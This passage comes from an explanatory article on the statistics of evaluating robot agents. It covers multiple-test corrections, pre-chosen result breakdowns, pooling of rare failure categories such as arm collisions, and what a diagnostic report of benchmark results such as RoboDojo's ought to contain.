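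The choice of method depends on how the result will be used. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is good enough for an engineer looking for things to investigate, because a false lead wastes only an afternoon. If a company announces that its agent has a better memory than a rival's, the difference should be significant under Holm's stricter method.

Correcting for multiple tests also requires more episodes. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real difference under Bonferroni's rule, each group needs about 1.5 times as many episodes for five tests as for one, and about 1.9 times as many for 20.

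Designers can reduce the number of tests they must correct for by naming a few main breakdowns of the results before they see any. RoboDojo's five groups would be a natural choice. The correction then covers five tests, and differences in the 42 separate tasks count as leads to check on fresh episodes. The choice has to come first because someone who looks through 42 tasks and then tests the most striking one has in effect run all 42 tests.

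Some categories are too rare to compare. In the 42 episodes that Wang and colleagues reviewed for each version, the robot's two arms hit each other six times with the default harness and never in the three versions that reused experience from earlier episodes. This difference is weak evidence that experience helped, because the arms also never collided when Astra used less reasoning effort, and the count ranged from 0 to 7 across all the reviewed versions.

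Pooling such a category with a related one gives larger numbers. Collisions between an arm and an object call for much the same remedy, better collision checking. Together the two kinds number 13 for the default, 3 to 6 for the versions with experience and 2 for low effort, which still gives no reason to credit experience. Counting the episodes with at least one collision would be safer still, since a single episode can contribute several. Evaluators should pool categories that share a remedy and choose them before they know which agent the choice favours.

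### What a diagnostic report contains

- The number of successes and attempts beside every percentage, so that 65% reads "13 of 20".
- A confidence interval for every score, with a note on whether it covers the same tasks run again or new tasks.
- The weights that combine episodes, tasks and groups into the headline score.
- The capability profile, and which of its columns the designers named in advance.
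- A difficulty curve for at least one factor, with the number of episodes at each level.
- Counts of each failure mode, with the labelling rule and the number of episodes in which that failure could have happened.
- The exact version of the model and the harness, with settings such as reasoning effort and the limit on decisions. Wang and colleagues kept the software that ran their harness at a single version throughout, so that an update couldn't change the results.
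- A recording and the result of every episode, including the failures.

Recordings go further than the item-by-item results that Burnell and colleagues ask for, because other researchers can use them to relabel the failures. RoboDojo publishes the videos and scores of its leaderboard entries and lets entrants appeal scores they think are wrong.

RoboColosseum, a larger project with Hugging Face, will offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 physical robots in 140 environments and publish every episode, including failures, according to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026). O’Shei expects the failures to be more useful than another leaderboard, because robots could learn from them how to recover. At the pace of RoboDojo's physical tests, 10,000 hours would allow about half a million trials. An agent as slow as AMP1 would complete about 130,000, and someone would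 still have to label what went wrong in them.
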